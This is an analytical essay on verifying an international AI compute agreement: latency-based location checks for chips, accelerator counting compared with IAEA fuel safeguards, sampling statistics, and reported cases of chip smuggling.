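Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if a round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Each landmark's timing places the chip within a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this overlap to rule out false claims about where a cloud GPU is.

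The result is usually too coarse for a count at one building. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the typical precision is only good enough to identify the country, though a landmark very close to the chip could do much better. To confirm over fibre that a chip was within a kilometre of a landmark, the verifier would need a reply within 10 microseconds, so every data center would need a trusted landmark on site or nearby.

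Variation in running time is a difficulty for fingerprints. Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds to run. A 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km and back. The owner could move the GPU to another country, and the extra delay would be indistinguishable from the normal variation. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem and say that a fingerprinting program needs a very consistent running time.

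An owner can also cheat by slowing the replies, which makes the circles so large that they rule out very little. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed lines can make a chip seem to be somewhere else. If the verifier assumes the slower, winding routes of the ordinary internet, a distant chip with a direct line can reply as quickly as a nearby one. Someone who takes over a landmark can falsify the times.

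Location verification is closer to wide use than most of the other electronic methods. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and NVIDIA has confirmed it is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification on exported AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists unsolved problems, including how to scale the method to millions of chips and how to use it at data centers kept offline for security.

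A bundle counter detects fuel when it moves, whereas a check of this kind flags a stolen accelerator only when it fails to respond. An accelerator may also fail to respond because it has broken down or because someone has switched it off for maintenance. The check would not detect someone smuggling in an unregistered accelerator, because it covers only registered ones.

When a chip stops transmitting, someone has to find it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to do this without sending inspectors to the site. The verifier would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from abroad in time. The method also works on chips that are switched off. They rate it as highly effective but novel. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognise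 a replica, and the agreement would first need a reliable registry of serial numbers to choose from.

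## How accurate would an accelerator count need to be, and what would it leave unverified?

A counter at a data center's door would record traffic, but an agreement would limit the accelerators inside. Inspectors could get from one to the other with the same bookkeeping that they use for a reactor core:

accelerators there now = accelerators there at the start + arrivals − departures

The IAEA calls this running total the book inventory. From time to time someone has to count the actual items, and that count is the physical inventory. According to the IAEA's glossary, the two should agree exactly for separate items, and inspectors should investigate if they don't.

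### How errors build up

Suppose that *N* accelerators pass the counter in a year and that it misses each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

expected misses = *N* × *p*

spread = √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

When several misses are expected, the actual number falls within two standard deviations of the expected number about 95% of the time. With 10,000 passages and a miss rate of one in a thousand, inspectors should expect about 10 misses, give or take 6.

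A missed arrival makes the book inventory too low, and a missed departure makes it too high. At a site that replaces broken accelerators one for one, these errors tend to cancel, so inspectors would need to match serial numbers as well as totals.

Missed departures by themselves keep adding up. Over four years, the expected number is four times the one-year figure, while the spread around it is only twice as large. A physical inventory resets the error to zero because inspectors replace the book figure with what they found. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have states update their chip registers at least every 90 days, but an update resets the error only if someone has checked the chips.

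### How many accelerators matter?

Accelerators have no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. The strictest candidate comes from the draft treaty, which would ban anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single NVIDIA H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which a training run would need approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, above which the treaty would ban the run.

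Other proposals suggest a looser limit. Baker's hypothetical agreement is meant to detect "many" advanced chips at undeclared locations, but he gives no number. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates that 10 H100s running at full speed for a year could train GPT-3, a model from 2020, while a projected model with a trillion parameters would take about 4,000. An agreement could therefore need to detect the loss of a dozen accelerators or of several thousand, depending on what it is meant to prevent.

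The limit might also need to shrink over time. The draft treaty's commentary cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If that continued, giving the same protection would mean lowering a limit of 16 to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. This is one reason the treaty would also restrict AI research.

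### How often do accelerators need replacing?

The replacement rate determines how much routine traffic the counter has to record. Avellar and Grunewald's figure of 0.45% a year is based on actual replacements at one supercomputing center. Failure rates from large training runs are much higher. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, derived a rate of about 9% a year from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, in which 16,384 H100s had 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures in 54 days.

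Meta later seems to have done better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions it classifies. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about 3% of GPUs a year.

Many failures do not lead to a replacement. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running 128 second-hand GPUs for a year. A restart or reset was enough to fix 50 of the 58 incidents, and only one GPU had to be replaced. But hardware can be much less reliable. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of about 30% a year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs ran from 2012 to 2019.

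For a modern data center, 0.45% and 9% make reasonable low and high cases.

### The reactor and the data center compared

Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, reports that each reactor adds 4,500 to 5,400 fuel bundles a year to its storage pool. The comparison below uses 5,000, which pass the counter in 2,500 pairs. The data center has 100,000 accelerators, and the comparison includes only departures, because a departure could put chips beyond the inspectors' reach. It assumes a miss rate of one in a thousand for both, because nobody has published an actual rate.

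| | CANDU reactor | Data center, 0.45% replaced a year | Data center, 9% replaced a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages a year | 2,500 pairs | 450 | 9,000 |
| Expected misses a year | 2.5 pairs (5 bundles) | 0.45 | 9 |
| Spread | 1.6 pairs (3 bundles) | 0.7 | 3 |
| Amount that matters | 114 bundles | 16 H100s | 16 H100s |
| Time until expected misses reach that amount | 23 years | 36 years | 21 months |
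| Miss rate that would reach it in one year | 2.3% | 3.6% | 0.18% |

The accelerator counter could be slightly less accurate than the bundle counter if there were few replacements, but it would have to be about thirteen times as accurate if there were many. If the limit were 4,000 accelerators instead of 16, even a poor counter would be accurate enough in either case.

Counting errors can also hide some theft. In the 9% case, inspectors would expect to find about 9 fewer accelerators than the books show, and a shortfall of 15 would not be surprising. Someone could therefore take six, and the shortfall would still look like normal error. Six accelerators are more than a third of the 16-chip limit, whereas six bundles are about a twentieth of a significant quantity.

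The original delivery would be the biggest source of error. If all 100,000 accelerators passed the same counter on arrival, it would miss about 100, or six times the limit. Inspectors would need to count the accelerators after installation and use that figure as the starting inventory.

### Why these figures cover only accidents

The formulas assume that the counter is equally likely to miss any accelerator. A thief would look for a route, a time or a disguise that makes a miss almost certain. Someone who took 20 accelerators one at a time past a counter that missed one in a thousand would almost certainly be caught. If they found an exit where the chance of a miss was 99%, they would get all 20 out undetected about 82% of the time:

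0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A long record of accurate counts at the main door doesn't show whether someone could smuggle accelerators out through another exit. To find out, inspectors would have to send people to try it with test items.

### Checking a random sample

A physical inventory catches a loss whichever way the accelerators left. Inspectors need not check every one. If they pick *n* of the *N* declared accelerators at random and *d* are missing, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing accelerator is approximately

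1 − (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)ᵈ

The IAEA plans its samples in a similar way. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency looks at the probability of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity.

The table shows the sample needed for a 90% chance of detection.

| Declared items | Missing | Sample needed |
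|---|---|---|
| 20,000 bundles in a pool | 114 | about 400 |
| 100,000 accelerators | 16 | about 13,400 |
| 100,000 accelerators | 100 | about 2,280 |
| 100,000 accelerators | 1,000 | about 230 |
| 100,000 accelerators | 4,000 | about 58 |

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, one inspector would need more than 13 years to check the sample of 13,400 and about three months to check the sample of 230. Sampling alone is therefore a practical way to detect large losses, but using it to enforce a 16-chip limit would take far more inspector time.

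The sample comes from the declared list, so it can't reveal accelerators that were never on it. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the site's power use with what its declared chips should need, which could reveal large additions. At about a kilowatt each, 100,000 declared accelerators use 100 megawatts, and 10,000 undeclared ones would add 10%. But 16 undeclared ones would add only 0.016%, which ordinary changes in workload would hide.

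### What a perfect count would not show

Even a perfectly accurate counter would carry forward any error in the starting inventory. If an operator left 1,000 accelerators out of the first declaration, the total would stay 1,000 too low. Under nuclear safeguards, a state must send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. The draft treaty would give states 120 days to find their chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. This would be hard for older chips, because manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators by 2023, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to locate many of them.

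The count would not show whether an accelerator works, so an operator could replace working chips with dead ones without changing the total. The draft treaty would treat broken and surplus chips as functional until inspectors had supervised their destruction. Old chips can still be useful. The ones in *DumpsterCluster* cost about $60 each and ran a language model with 70 billion parameters.

The count also would not show how powerful the chips are. If an operator replaced 100,000 H100s with the same number of chips that were 2.5 times as fast, the count would not change, but the site would have the computing power of 250,000 H100s. Seven of the faster chips would be equivalent to 17.5 H100s, which exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 16. The treaty also limits a cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which five chips with 288 gigabytes each would exceed. Inspectors would therefore have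 to record each chip's model as well as the number of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes checks on chip models and on a site's total computing power among inspectors' tasks.

The largest gap concerns use. By the treaty's own arithmetic, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned scale of training. A declared site with 100,000 H100s could reach it in less than three hours without moving a single chip:

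16 × 730 days ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.12 days

### Undeclared sites and smuggling

A door counter can't detect an undeclared data center. How easily intelligence agencies could find one depends on its size. According to the draft treaty's commentary, sites with 100,000 accelerators are easy to find because of their buildings and power use, and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find too. The commentary describes detection as uncertain for sites with 1,000, and says that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

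A suspected case of chip smuggling to China shows how many accelerators can go unaccounted for. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents servers to Chinese customers and reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips between 2023 and November 2025. When NVIDIA audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many chips were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

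With 37% of the chips missing, a check of six serial numbers chosen at random would have had a 94% chance of including at least one missing chip. Finding the gap did not require a precise count, but for more than two years, apparently, nobody independent had compared the import records with what was in the racks.

Grunewald's other cases are also large. A Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion in servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. Another set of shipments reportedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, though some may be the same chips as Megaspeed's. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four US federal cases since 2025 involving shell companies and false paperwork.

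NVIDIA has played down the scale of smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Several of the larger figures come from press reports or disputed allegations, so the true total is uncertain. But even a hundredth of the alleged 240,000 smuggled chips would be 150 times the 16-chip limit.

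All these chips evaded export controls, which China's government did not agree to. A treaty would at least oblige both sides to help find missing chips, though a government that wanted to cheat could protect the smugglers.

Production records offer a way to estimate how many chips are missing without knowing where they are:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips at declared sites − chips destroyed

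The draft treaty would monitor production from the fabrication of chips and their memory through final assembly, then track each chip until it is installed at a declared site. If factories had made 10 million accelerators, even a 0.1% error in the records would still leave 10,000 unaccounted for. Inspectors might be able to find those 10,000 if they were kept together, but finding them would be much harder if they were split among 200 sites with 50 each.

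### Is counting the right priority?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.) argues that states have to find and register existing chips as well as track new ones. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, it argues, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Owners whose chips nobody had located could also decline to install monitoring software. The paper adds that if chips were gathered at known sites and a state broke the agreement, others could watch those sites closely and shut them down if necessary.

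Shavit gives more weight to use and production. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and inspectors would need to find just one chip that had taken part in a forbidden run, which gets easier as the run gets bigger. If an owner had 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to make about 24,300 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a GPT-3-sized run within a month, but only 60 for a run the size of the projected trillion-parameter model's. Shavit would track new chips from the factory, and expects older, untracked ones to matter less as chips improve.

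This method requires a complete directory of chips to sample from, and it depends on features that many existing chips lack. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training AI or doing other work, such as climate modelling.

The main disagreement is about old chips. If the world's stock of accelerators doubles every year and now stands at 10 million, the chips that existed three years ago make up at most an eighth of the total, but that could still be 1.25 million chips. An agreement that banned only the largest training runs could probably still work if inspectors lost track of some old chips, since anyone planning such a run would have to gather thousands in one place or link them together. With a limit of 16, inspectors would have to find nearly all of the old chips.
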